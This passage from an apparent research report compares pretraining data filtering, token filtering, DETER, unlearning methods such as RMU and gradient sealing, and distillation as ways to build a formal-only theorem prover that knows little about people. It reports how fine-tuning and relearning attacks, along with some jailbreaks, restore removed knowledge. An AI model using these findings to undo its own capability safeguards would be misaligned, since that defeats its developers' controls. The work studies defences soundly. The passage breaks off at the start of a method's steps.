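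The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. In earlier work by other teams, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. Skill at persuasion probably falls between a fact and a tendency. It depends partly on things a person could look up, but almost any conversation teaches some of it, so a blocklist of psychology terms would miss most of the relevant text.

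### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents removes good text when only one sentence is at fault, and it misses unwanted sentences in documents about something else. Models can learn a lot from such stray text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from a few English pages that quoted some French. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford describe this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

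The researchers chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology, its nearest neighbour, as the knowledge they most wanted to keep. To label tokens, they used a tool that splits the internal activity of a general model, Gemma 2 9B, into thousands of features, and they picked out 600 that respond to medical content. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond strongly to it, or if at least one responds and the token is next to a medical one. Labelling a whole training set this way would take too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing depending on the words around it.

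Once the classifier has marked the tokens, a builder can either mask their loss or replace them. In the sentence "The river flooded in May and forty people caught cholera," suppose the classifier has marked "cholera." With loss masking, the network still receives the word as input and can use it to predict what follows, but it is not trained to predict the word itself. With replacement, the network receives a placeholder instead, and it is not trained to predict the placeholder either. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the network may still learn something about cholera from seeing the word in context. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

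Rathi and Radford trained networks of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and a general model rated their free-response answers ten to twenty times lower for correctness than those of an unfiltered model. One answer gave a red eye as a possible cause of a red eye. Scores in the humanities and in sciences other than biology and medicine did not drop.

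Token replacement also slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold at 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. To get these figures, the researchers measured each filtered model's loss on medical text and calculated how much pretraining computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. Loss is the average penalty for a model's predictions of the next token, and it falls as the predictions improve. An unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the token-replacement model to match its loss on medical text.

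The slowdown is easier to grasp as a reduction in model size. In these experiments the amount of training text grows in step with the network, so computing grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. The token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million. By the same arithmetic, the document-filtered model was equivalent to one of about 330 million. The slowdown increased with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a large filtered model, but it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

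To test how easily the models could relearn the removed knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until each matched the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token replacement needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the model treated with RMU, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the document-filtered one needed 1.5 times as many.

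When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They compensated by making the classifier stricter, so that it removed nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and then training a larger network, which could learn the wanted material from what remained. This approach requires plenty of remaining text.

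Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-replacement model refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model and no more of the ordinary ones, probably because the network can tell the kind of text it has trained on from the kind it hasn't. A formal-only reasoner might learn to refuse ordinary prose in the same way, which could be useful if it receives questions it shouldn't answer, but nobody has tried this with a prover.

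### Training against the unwanted text

Glarou and Jaggi remove medical documents from the training data, but also use some of them during training. They rank the pages of an educational web collection by medical content and remove the most medical ones until a fifth of all tokens is gone. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more likely. After every 50 ordinary steps, the network takes one gradient ascent step, which makes the correct next token less likely, on some of the removed text, drawn from the most medical 5% of the collection. The ordinary steps in between protect the network's other abilities. The method, DETER, adds about 2% to the computation.

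Glarou and Jaggi call this suppression during pretraining. Recovering the medical knowledge afterwards takes more fine-tuning than it does after filtering alone, whereas knowledge suppressed in a finished model is easy to recover. The table shows their results for networks of 1,030 million parameters. The question columns give the extra loss compared with an unfiltered network of the same size, so higher numbers are better for medicine and worse for biology. The last two columns give the amount of PubMed text, in tokens and in weight updates of 40,960 tokens each, that a network needed to match the unfiltered network's loss on PubMed articles.

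| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | PubMed tokens to recover | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 2 to 3 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 3 to 4 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 5 to 6 |
| Document filtering with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | about 51 |

RMU gave the worst scores on medical questions before fine-tuning, so a tester who only asked questions would rank it first. But reversing it took only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much text as reversing document filtering, at every model size. Reversing DETER took 3 times as much text as reversing document filtering at 113 million parameters and 20 times as much at 1,030 million, and DETER did little more damage to biology.

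An optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, keeps running averages of its recent steps. In a 113-million-parameter network, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 when the ordinary and reversed steps shared these averages, but by only 0.57 when they had separate ones. Resistance to fine-tuning was about the same in both cases. Someone who tried the method with shared averages could easily conclude that it ruins the model's performance on everything near the forbidden subject.

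DETER's advantage over token filtering also shrank with further fine-tuning. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 16 million tokens, the DETER and token-filtered networks ended with about the same loss on medical questions. Both were still worse at medicine than the document-filtered network. Glarou and Jaggi tested only one subject, pretrained each network once, and used networks of at most about a billion parameters.

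A builder concerned about safety also needs to know whether the network lacks medical knowledge or has only learned to predict medical text badly. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that, without filtering, a large network might have enough capacity to keep the knowledge while the reversed steps train it to predict medical text badly. Filtering makes this less likely because the ordinary steps no longer teach much medicine, but Glarou and Jaggi leave inspecting the networks to check this to later work.

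### Why the recovery figures disagree

O'Brien and colleagues report that document filtering withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi undid it with 100,000, a roughly 3,000-fold difference. Part of this comes from the size of the models, since a model pretrained on more text usually takes more text to change. But the gap is still about a hundredfold when fine-tuning is measured as a share of pretraining data, with 0.055% for O'Brien's models and 0.0005% for the smaller ones.

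Most of the remaining difference between the two results probably comes from how each team defined recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about specialised facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how long a network took to match the unfiltered network's loss on PubMed articles. That loss counts every token, including the stock phrases and layout of a research paper. The unfiltered network had learned mostly from web pages and had no fine-tuning on PubMed, so a filtered network could catch up partly by learning the style and format of medical papers.

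Glarou and Jaggi's measurements support this explanation. At 521 million parameters, the document-filtered network matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text after 0.12 million tokens of fine-tuning. But its loss on medical questions was then 1.54 higher than the unfiltered network's, up from 1.37 higher before fine-tuning. DETER's 2.09 million tokens should likewise be read as the amount of fine-tuning needed to predict medical text again, not to regain medical competence.

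Medicine is also a broad subject where general patterns help with many questions, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of narrow technical findings that few documents contain. A few million tokens of medical articles will teach the common patterns but might not include a particular finding.

Neighbouring knowledge left in the data also helps an attacker. Glarou and Jaggi's classifier was not meant to remove non-medical biology, psychiatry, public health or childcare, because their definition of medicine excludes them. A model trained on text about cells, diet and epidemics already has most of the vocabulary of a medical paper. Token filtering removes more of this material because it also hides medical passages inside surviving documents, which probably explains why it doubled the resources needed for recovery. But neighbouring knowledge can't explain the whole gap between the two teams' results,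 because O'Brien's weak-filter model was also trained on plenty of approved science and still resisted recovery.

The two teams that tested token filtering also disagree on how much it improves on document filtering. In the relearning test, Rathi and Radford found a nearly ninefold advantage, while Glarou and Jaggi found only about a twofold one. The teams' largest networks differed in size, and they set their document filters differently. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch 99% of medical documents, although more than half of what it deleted was not medical. Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance missed medical documents against wrongly deleted ones, which lets more medical documents through and makes document filtering look weaker. They also removed unrelated tokens from the medical text they scored their models on, so stock phrases counted for less.

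An oracle model passes the relearning test almost by definition, but these results suggest that it could still learn the missing subject with little training if it knows the neighbouring ones. A network trained only on formal proofs should be harder to teach about people, because it would first have to learn English and then most of what people write about in English. None of these experiments tested a network trained on such narrow data, so this is a prediction.

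### From a blocklist to an allowlist

All three teams removed one subject and kept the rest, but the builder of a formal-only reasoner wants to discard nearly everything. Nobody could list every topic that reveals something about people, so a blocklist would let some through. An allowlist admits only approved material, so it also excludes the topics its author forgot.

An allowlist that relies on a classifier can admit a lot of ordinary text even if the classifier rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that 2% of a 550-billion-token collection, or 11 billion tokens, is mathematics. If a classifier finds all of it but wrongly accepts 1% of everything else, it lets in about 5.4 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would make up about a third of the filtered corpus. That is far more than the small amount of French that GPT-2 learned from.

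Using only approved sources, such as Mathlib and the Metamath library, is safer than searching the web for text that resembles mathematics. A proof assistant can check that a file is valid formal mathematics, and a short program can strip out comments and authors' names because the language marks where they begin. Descriptive lemma names would remain unless the builder scrambled them.

Mathematical prose is harder to filter. The previous section gave reasons for keeping worked solutions in ordinary language, but research papers also contain acknowledgements, historical remarks and examples from economics, and question sites contain many exchanges in which people are patient or rude to one another. Token filtering would suit this material because it could keep an argument while hiding an acknowledgement in the same document. However, the classifier would have to recognise traces of people,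 a vaguer target than medical terms, and there is no published test of how well that works.

DETER is harder to adapt. Its reversed steps would have to suppress ordinary English while the network learned mathematical English, and the two are much closer than medicine and biology. Glarou and Jaggi found that DETER harmed biology more than any other kept subject they tested. A prover could similarly lose the ability to read a problem or write a plan. The method might work better if the allowlist contained only formal files, because there would be very little English to protect.

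### How large a prover the data can support

An allowlist leaves much less text than a general model is trained on, which limits the size of the network worth training. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, follow a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. GPT-f, the early prover for Metamath, was trained on 16 billion tokens of mathematical text before its formal training, which by this rule suits a network of 0.8 billion parameters. The table applies the rule in reverse, from parameters to tokens, to provers from the previous section.

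| Prover | Parameters | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Compared with GPT-f's 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, 700-million version | 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 0.9 times |
| AlphaProof | 3 billion | 60 billion | 3.8 times |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small version | 7 billion | 140 billion | 8.8 times |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 640 billion | 40 times |

In 2020, one team trained its network on 16 billion tokens, and more are probably available today. Four times the 2020 amount would be enough to train a network the size of AlphaProof, but not one the size of Goedel-Prover-V2.

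The rule describes how to use computing power efficiently, but a builder can train on more or fewer tokens per parameter than it recommends. AlphaProof trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and O'Brien's models on about 80. At AlphaProof's ratio, 16 billion tokens would support only 160 million parameters. A builder with little data can also train a larger network by repeating the same text several times, though the network learns less from each pass.

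Formal libraries alone are far smaller. GPT-f's formal training data contained about 3 million proof steps. Assuming 100 tokens per step, which is a guess, that is 300 million tokens, enough for 15 million parameters under the rule. The 160-million-parameter network trained only on these proofs was about ten times too large by this standard, but it still proved 29% of the held-out theorems.

The GPT-f results suggest that a shortage of formal text limits the gains from a larger network. Without pretraining on any other text, the 700-million-parameter network proved only 2.6 percentage points more theorems than the 160-million-parameter one. When both were first pretrained on general web pages, the larger network's lead was 7.3 points. However, this is one experiment with two network sizes, and the extra text was web pages, which an allowlist forbids.

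None of the filtering experiments tested theorem proving. The nearest evidence is that Rathi and Radford's models kept their scores on science and mathematics subjects after losing medicine, but they still had most of their training text. In another experiment, the researchers removed up to half of all tokens, and performance on subjects other than medicine suffered, although larger networks came closer to knowing little medicine and much of the rest. A builder with an allowlist can't rely on scale in this way, because there isn't enough text to train a much larger network. A prover filtered this strictly would probably be weaker than one of the same size that started from general text, at least until it had practised on many generated problems.

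### What synthetic proofs could add

Generated proofs are the obvious way to enlarge the corpus. If the 80 million Lean statements that AlphaProof practised on each came with a proof or disproof, and each statement and its proof or disproof averaged 500 tokens together (another guess), they would add 40 billion tokens. With GPT-f's 16 billion, that would be enough to train a network of 2.8 billion parameters, nearly the size of AlphaProof.

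However, token counts overstate the value of generated data. GPT-f needed only 100 extra proofs to master most nine-digit additions, so a million more could not have taught it much. The difficulty of generated proofs also depends on the method used to make them. A program that combines known rules at random will mostly produce theorems that are long but shallow, and a network trained on them may become good at proofs of that kind. AlphaGeometry's success with synthetic proofs may not carry over to other subjects, because its domain is narrow.

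A builder could also filter the generated data by difficulty, a step included in the designs of both Minimo and the formal-logic scheme. This would shrink the corpus and make each remaining token more useful for training. The filter needs a prover good enough to measure difficulty, so the corpus would have to grow along with the model, and the builder would spend compute on many failed proof attempts.

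AlphaProof's statements began as problems that people wrote. A builder who reuses them gets a better curriculum than random generation would provide, but the model may also learn something about the people who set the problems from which ones they chose. This leak is small compared with the billions of tokens of prose that the allowlist keeps out, and many builders would accept it in exchange for a stronger prover.

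## Unlearning knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning changes a finished model's weights through brief fine-tuning, sometimes only about a hundred updates. Unlike filtering, it doesn't need a new pretraining run.

### Fine-tuning with two goals

*GRU* (2025) treats forgetting and retaining as two objectives and makes the usual assumption that the forget set is far smaller than the model's training data. The builder trains the network to lower the sum of two losses, one for each objective.

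Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, define three common versions:

```
gradient difference:   L = −L_forget + L_retain
maximizing entropy:    L = L_uniform + L_retain
RMU:                   L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

L_misdirect = average of ‖h(x) − r‖²      over the forget set
L_preserve  = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²  over the retain set
```

In gradient difference, both terms are the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The minus sign turns training on the forget set into gradient ascent, the reversed training that DETER uses. If the forget set contains the sentence "After refusing a large favour, people often agree to a small one," gradient difference lowers the probability of "one" but doesn't determine which word replaces it. The loss on a forgotten sentence can also rise without limit, so a long run can wreck the network unless the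 retain term counteracts the damage.

Maximizing entropy gives the network a definite target, the uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. L_uniform measures how far the network's predictions are from that distribution. After "a small", for example, the network should give "one" the same probability as "giraffe".

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Training pushes the activations for forget-set text at a chosen layer towards a random vector, so the later layers receive noise whenever the text concerns a forgotten subject. "The WMDP Benchmark" introduced RMU in 2024 along with the WMDP tests, and researchers have used RMU as a standard comparison since.

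Lee and colleagues tried these losses on a network trained in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forget set and addition and subtraction as the retain set. After entropy maximization, the network was 80% accurate on the retain set and 1.3% accurate on the forget set. After RMU, it was 62% accurate on the retain set and 6.8% accurate on the forget set.

### A forget set for people, persuasion and the world

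Even a small subject takes many training questions to cover. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) wanted models to forget single topics, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They broke this event into 25 facts and wrote a direct and a reverse question about each, such as "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" and "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" With 15 rewordings of every question, this one event required 750 training questions.

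After unlearning with RMU, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave 8% of the facts when asked directly but 96% when asked in reverse. When a fact counted as forgotten only if no question in any form drew it out, RMU had removed nothing. The other methods improved a great deal when trained on these questions instead of an earlier, narrower set. One of them, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forget set's answers as examples of bad responses. The share of facts that at least one question could still draw out of the NPO model fell from 96% to 12%.

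A model made to unlearn a psychology textbook could fail in the same way. It might be unable to define anchoring, the tactic of opening a negotiation with an extreme figure, but still use it. Peleg and colleagues tested only facts, whereas persuasion is partly a tendency to behave in certain ways. Removing knowledge of how people think may not remove the skill either. If models persuade without reasoning about what their listeners believe, as the title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) states, a forget set about other people's beliefs would miss much of what makes them persuasive. No one seems to have published an attempt to unlearn persuasion.

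Another option is to have the model write its own forget set. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an attempt to remove all coding ability from a model. The researchers gave the original model programming tasks and collected 1,009 different programs, compared with the 374 reference solutions that came with the tasks. Unlearning from these programs reduced coding ability more than any of the methods they compared it with. This approach is appealing for a subject as wide as people and the world because nobody has to guess what the model knows. But someone still has to write the prompts, and the forget set will miss any knowledge they don't elicit.

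Models that reason in words before answering need a broader forget set. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for such models as removing the forgotten material from the reasoning as well as from the answer, because a model can reconstruct a missing fact from others as it reasons. A prover that plans in English could likewise reconstruct a forgotten fact about human behaviour from the facts that remain.

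### What to keep, and text that belongs to both sets

The retain set determines how far the forgetting spreads. In one test, Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning with the narrower question set, in which the word appeared only in material to forget, the models gave wrong answers or gibberish under every method except the team's own. Gradient difference also cut accuracy from 36% to 6% on unrelated questions that had the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones.

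Mathematics borrows many ordinary words, including "group", "field", "normal" and "kernel". A forget set drawn from conversations and news will contain them, so the retain set must include their mathematical uses, as in "every subgroup of index two is normal." Proofs also share sentence patterns with persuasive writing. For example, a proof by contradiction or a sales pitch could begin with "Suppose you are right. Then it follows that..." A careful builder would therefore pair each group of forget examples with similar-looking mathematical examples, and also retain the Lean proofs, supplied lemmas and worked solutions that a prover needs.

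Some text fits both the forget set and the retain set. For example, a word problem might say that Maria borrows 200 euros from her cousin, repays 15 a week and wants to know what she owes after six weeks. The subtraction is mathematics, but the problem also contains information about families and debt. If the builder puts it in both sets with equal weight, the two terms of gradient difference cancel exactly and the problem has no effect on training. With entropy maximization, the network ends up giving the right answer only part of the probability. RMU moves the activations partway towards noise.

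*RA²* (2026) explains mathematically how unlearning damages knowledge close to the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all push the network's internal states for forgotten text away from those for retained text. Its proposed method instead steers them towards states that retained text already uses. This may do less damage to neighbouring knowledge, but it remains unclear what happens when one sentence contains both content to forget and content to retain.

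A builder can avoid some of these conflicts by rewriting the text. Maria's problem can become "compute 200 − 6·15", which loses only the skill of translating stories into mathematics, and a separate general model can do the translation. Docstrings, the English comments that explain Lean definitions, are also easy to delete, but deleting them removes hints about when a lemma is useful. For informal proofs, a builder could adapt token filtering by applying the retain loss only to the mathematical tokens.

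### Damage to mathematics and reasoning

Unlearning knowledge from a reasoning model often damages its reasoning too. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports experiments on two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The researchers removed the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP and tested the models on competition mathematics and hard science questions. An early version of their method, which adapted RMU to erase the reasoning as well as the answers, reduced accuracy to 0.00% on all of these tests. A revised version, R²MU, added protection for reasoning skills and preserved them better than any other method they tried.

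That repair may not work on all models. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested R²MU on models that process images as well as text, and found that it severely damaged their reasoning. Some models just repeated "wait". The other methods that change weights also lowered reasoning scores on every part of the test, even though none targeted reasoning.

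These experiments removed narrow subjects that have little to do with mathematics. Code is closer to mathematics, and a builder worried about hacking might put it in the forget set. *Reveal and Release* used school mathematics problems as the retain set for its coding experiment because earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. Lean proofs are both code and mathematics, so removing programming in general would be risky.

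*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) presents methods for suppressing a model's skill in mathematics, coding or a particular language. They cut performance on the targeted skill by more than 80%, and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. This suggests that broad skills are at least partly separable inside a network. However, the methods intervene while the model runs and involve no training, so anyone who has the weights can leave out the intervention and use the original model.

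None of this work measured theorem proving. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) is the closest proposal. To test whether models can rediscover mathematics, it proposes making a model forget a theorem, its paraphrases and the lemmas leading up to it, then asking for a new proof in Lean. A builder could adapt this design by removing world knowledge instead and counting how many Lean theorems the model can still prove.

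### How quickly the knowledge returns

Short fine-tuning runs undo most unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested a new method, K-FADE, alongside RMU and ELM on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. Whichever method had been used, 200 fine-tuning updates of eight texts each restored nearly all the lost performance on WMDP-Bio. A company that keeps the weights and only sells fine-tuning as a service can reapply K-FADE's change with little compute after each customer's run, but someone who releases a prover's weights can't do this for the people who fine-tune it.

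Newer methods look better until someone attacks the unlearned model. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that an automated judge scored best of eight at making a model forget a few fictional authors while remembering the rest. Both it and the runner-up scored worse after the model was fine-tuned for one pass on the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, across several models, the methods that looked best before such an attack recovered the most forgotten knowledge after it. RMU had brought Zephyr's accuracy on the hazardous questions close to guessing, and relearning raised it by 28 percentage points.

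In the TRIAGE results, gradient ascent damaged Zephyr so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%. Fine-tuning raised that accuracy to 55%, and it also raised Zephyr's score on the subject it was meant to forget by about 17 points. A builder who saw only the second increase could mistake a general repair of the model for the return of the unlearned knowledge.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that RMU-style models fully recovered the forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning on a few texts from the same subject or a related one, but not after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that unrelated Wikipedia articles did break safeguards of this type, so resistance to unrelated text isn't dependable. Fine-tuning on one of the two hazardous subjects, biology or computer security, also restored knowledge of the other. This may be because these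 methods redirect all forgotten text in a similar way, so undoing the redirection for one subject undoes it for the rest.

Some defences slow the recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the test that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024, in which the attacker retrains the model on some forgotten facts and then asks about others. The researchers compared models that had the same scores before the attack, so that a low starting score wouldn't be mistaken for resistance. Their defence still left less to recover on two datasets, but it is only a partial fix. Lee and colleagues found that even a model fine-tuned to match an oracle's answers relearned quickly, which casts doubt on any method that adjusts only outputs.

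### Gradient sealing

Gradient sealing, published in September 2026, tries to prevent relearning directly. Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that ordinary unlearning controls a model's current outputs, while an attacker's progress depends on the gradients that forbidden text produces in the network.

Two networks can look equally ignorant after unlearning and still differ in how quickly an attacker can restore the knowledge. Suppose a tiny network's forbidden output is w × u, where u is an internal signal and w is the weight applied to it. Setting w to 0 makes the output 0 for any value of u. If an attacker then takes one training step of size η to push the output toward 1, the gradient on w is proportional to u, so w becomes ηu and the output becomes ηu². The output is therefore η when u is 1 but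 only 0.01η when u is 0.1, although it was 0 in both cases before the attack.

Large networks contain many gates, each of which computes a number u from its input and passes it through a curve called SiLU. The gradient that reaches a gate's weights is multiplied by the slope of this curve, so a gate whose u stays far below zero barely learns. The slope's magnitude is 0.5 at u = 0, about 0.05 at u = −4, and about 0.001 at u = −9.

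The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text for 100 updates, to see which gates' values rise as the copy learns. It selects some of those gates, typically 5% in each of two to four layers, and discards the copy. It then trains the original model with three losses: one to suppress forbidden answers, one to preserve ordinary abilities, and a seal loss that penalises each selected gate by the square of the amount by which its value, u, exceeds a threshold such as −4.

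Li and colleagues tested this in two situations. In the first, they tried to stop six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from learning about invented authors they had never encountered. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 200 questions about 20 authors, and the defender had either the same questions or different questions about the same authors. In the second, Zephyr already had hazardous knowledge. The defender used half the WMDP documents for unlearning, and the attacker trained the model on the other half for up to 150 updates.

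The table gives some of the results as percentages, and lower percentages mean better protection. The WMDP figures are accuracy after 125 updates. The figures for the authors are the share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model could complete correctly after five passes through the questions.

| Test | No defence | RMU | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
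| WMDP, computer security | 43.8 | 32.5 | 30.2 |
| Authors, Llama 1B, different questions | 16.3 | 16.2 | 12.4 |
| Authors, Qwen 9B, different questions | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Authors, Qwen 9B, same questions | 90.9 | 87.0 | 45.1 |

Sealing ranked first or second among the defences in 34 of 36 comparisons on the author questions, but it gave the largest Qwen model no protection unless the defender had the attacker's exact questions. On WMDP it beat RMU by one or two points, and the attack was probably too mild to distinguish the two. RMU on the same Zephyr model lost nearly all its protection in the K-FADE experiments, where the learning rate was 2.5 times higher and the attacker trained on text from the forget set.

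The seals also loosened. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the share of the selected gates' values below −4 fell from about 3.3% before the attack to 0.6% after ten passes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sealing lowered the model's starting point, but that their results did not show it learned more slowly. They ran each of these follow-up tests once.

The bigger difficulty for a formal-only reasoner is that sealed models can still learn subjects considered harmless. In a test of this ability, sealed models fine-tuned on economics learned it almost as well as undefended ones. The result was counted as a success, but a builder who wants a model ignorant of people would forbid economics too. The mathematical argument behind sealing assumes that the directions in the weights that affect the forbidden skill can be separated from the rest. That is plausible for facts about 20 authors, but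 a prover that reads English would need many of the gates that learn about people.

### Forgetting everything except one subject

Most unlearning experiments try to remove a limited body of knowledge and keep a much larger one. In the WMDP experiments above, the biology forget set held about 24,000 documents and the retain set about 61,000, and the model was also meant to keep the rest of its knowledge. Building a formal-only reasoner would mean removing far more knowledge than is kept, as it does in filtering.

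Unlearning could be easier in one respect when the goal is a formal-only reasoner. Peleg and colleagues explain that a narrow forget set is hard to use partly because the knowledge to retain is "everything else", which nobody can list. Someone building a prover can list much of what should stay, as with an allowlist.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They specify only the subject to keep, which was medicine in one experiment and mathematics in another. They have the model generate 40,000 varied texts as the forget set, then train it to maximize the entropy of its predictions on them, which pushes those predictions towards uniform. At the same time, they fine-tune it on 40,000 worked mathematics problems. The model's own text produced more forgetting than text from Wikipedia or a broad web collection. Breadth also mattered, since jailbreaks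 succeeded 33% to 40% of the time when the generated user prompts were only 16 tokens long, but almost never when they were 64.

The unlearned models kept their mathematical skill. The table compares them with the original models and with the same models fine-tuned on mathematics without unlearning. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

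| Model | GSM8K: original | Fine-tuned only | Unlearned | MATH: original | Fine-tuned only | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 13.1 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3B | 18.5 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 1B | 42.7 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 8.7 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 71.3 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 14.4 |

The most important comparison is with plain fine-tuning, where the only clear loss is six points on GSM8K for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. This is the best evidence that a builder can suppress nearly everything else in a model and keep its mathematics, but it comes from small models and from problems much easier than those that provers attempt. The retain set also has to include the skill being kept. When Sasaki and colleagues retained medicine instead of mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 71.3% to 0.4%.

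Some general knowledge survived, though the researchers tested this only on the models that kept medicine. The same 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of everyday physical common sense fell from 77% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The models also still responded to some requests about people that had little to do with medicine, such as how to comfort a friend whose dog had died and how to write an apology to a customer. The researchers suggest this happens because the network represents some general inputs close to medical ones. A model that kept school word problems would probably keep some knowledge of shopping, families and money for the same reason.

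Fine-tuning undid much of the forgetting. After the researchers trained one of their models on 400 examples of general instructions and responses, about 40% of harmful requests succeeded, up from almost none. They conclude that the method suppresses capabilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

Existing unlearning methods fail against a determined attacker even when they target a narrow hazard. But text that would help the attacker restore that knowledge is hard to obtain, an advantage O'Brien and colleagues noted for filtering, and training on unrelated text sometimes doesn't restore it. For a model meant to know only mathematics, almost all text is related to the knowledge that was removed.

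Even training on mathematical text may revive unlearned knowledge. According to the subtitle of *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), a paper on Goedel-Prover, Lean-specific training data reactivated the model's general ability to use software tools. That ability had faded through ordinary specialisation, not unlearning. Still, the builder of a formal-only reasoner would normally continue training it on Lean after unlearning, and would need to check whether that training revives other abilities or knowledge.

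## Distilling the proving skill into a new network

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge because the network's weights still contain much of it. With distillation, a builder can keep the network's behavior and discard its weights. The builder trains a new network, the student, to imitate the unlearned model, the teacher.

The student can learn from more than the teacher's finished text. After the words "We prove this by", a teacher might give a probability of 60% to "induction", 30% to "contradiction" and 10% to everything else. Ordinary training would show the student only the word that came next. With soft labels, the student trains to reproduce all the probabilities, usually by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

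```
KL = Σ p_teacher(v) · log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )    over every token v
```

The sum is zero only when both networks give every token the same probability. With hard labels, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. A builder who can't see the teacher's probabilities has to use hard labels.

### Copying a model that never had the knowledge

Lee and colleagues began with the best possible result of unlearning, a model whose outputs match an oracle's. They pretrained a reference network of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and an oracle of the same design on English alone. They then trained the reference network to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence approached zero. After that, it responded to Korean as if it had never been trained on any. They also trained a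 randomly initialized network to match the oracle in the same way.

In the relearning test, each network trained on Korean for 500 updates, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean that the reference network had been trained on. The researchers tried ten learning rates and judged each network by the attacker's best result. The reference network recovered its Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student with random starting weights was about as slow as the oracle. The same thing happened with a 300-million-parameter network in arithmetic, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

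Both students copied the same targets on the same text, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The KL divergence depends only on a network's outputs, so once those match the teacher's, training stops changing the weights, even if they still encode Korean.

The tiny network from the previous section, whose forbidden output is w × u, shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts with w = 0.1 and u = 1 and is trained to output 0. Each number's gradient is proportional to the other number, so w at first falls about ten times as fast as u, and u is still above 0.99 when the output reaches 0. An attacker's first training step then raises w by nearly the full step size. In a fresh network, w and u might both be 0.01. The output is already close to 0, so there is little to train away, and the attacker's first step changes w by a hundredth of the step size.

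### Unlearn-and-Distill

A builder who had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has three steps:

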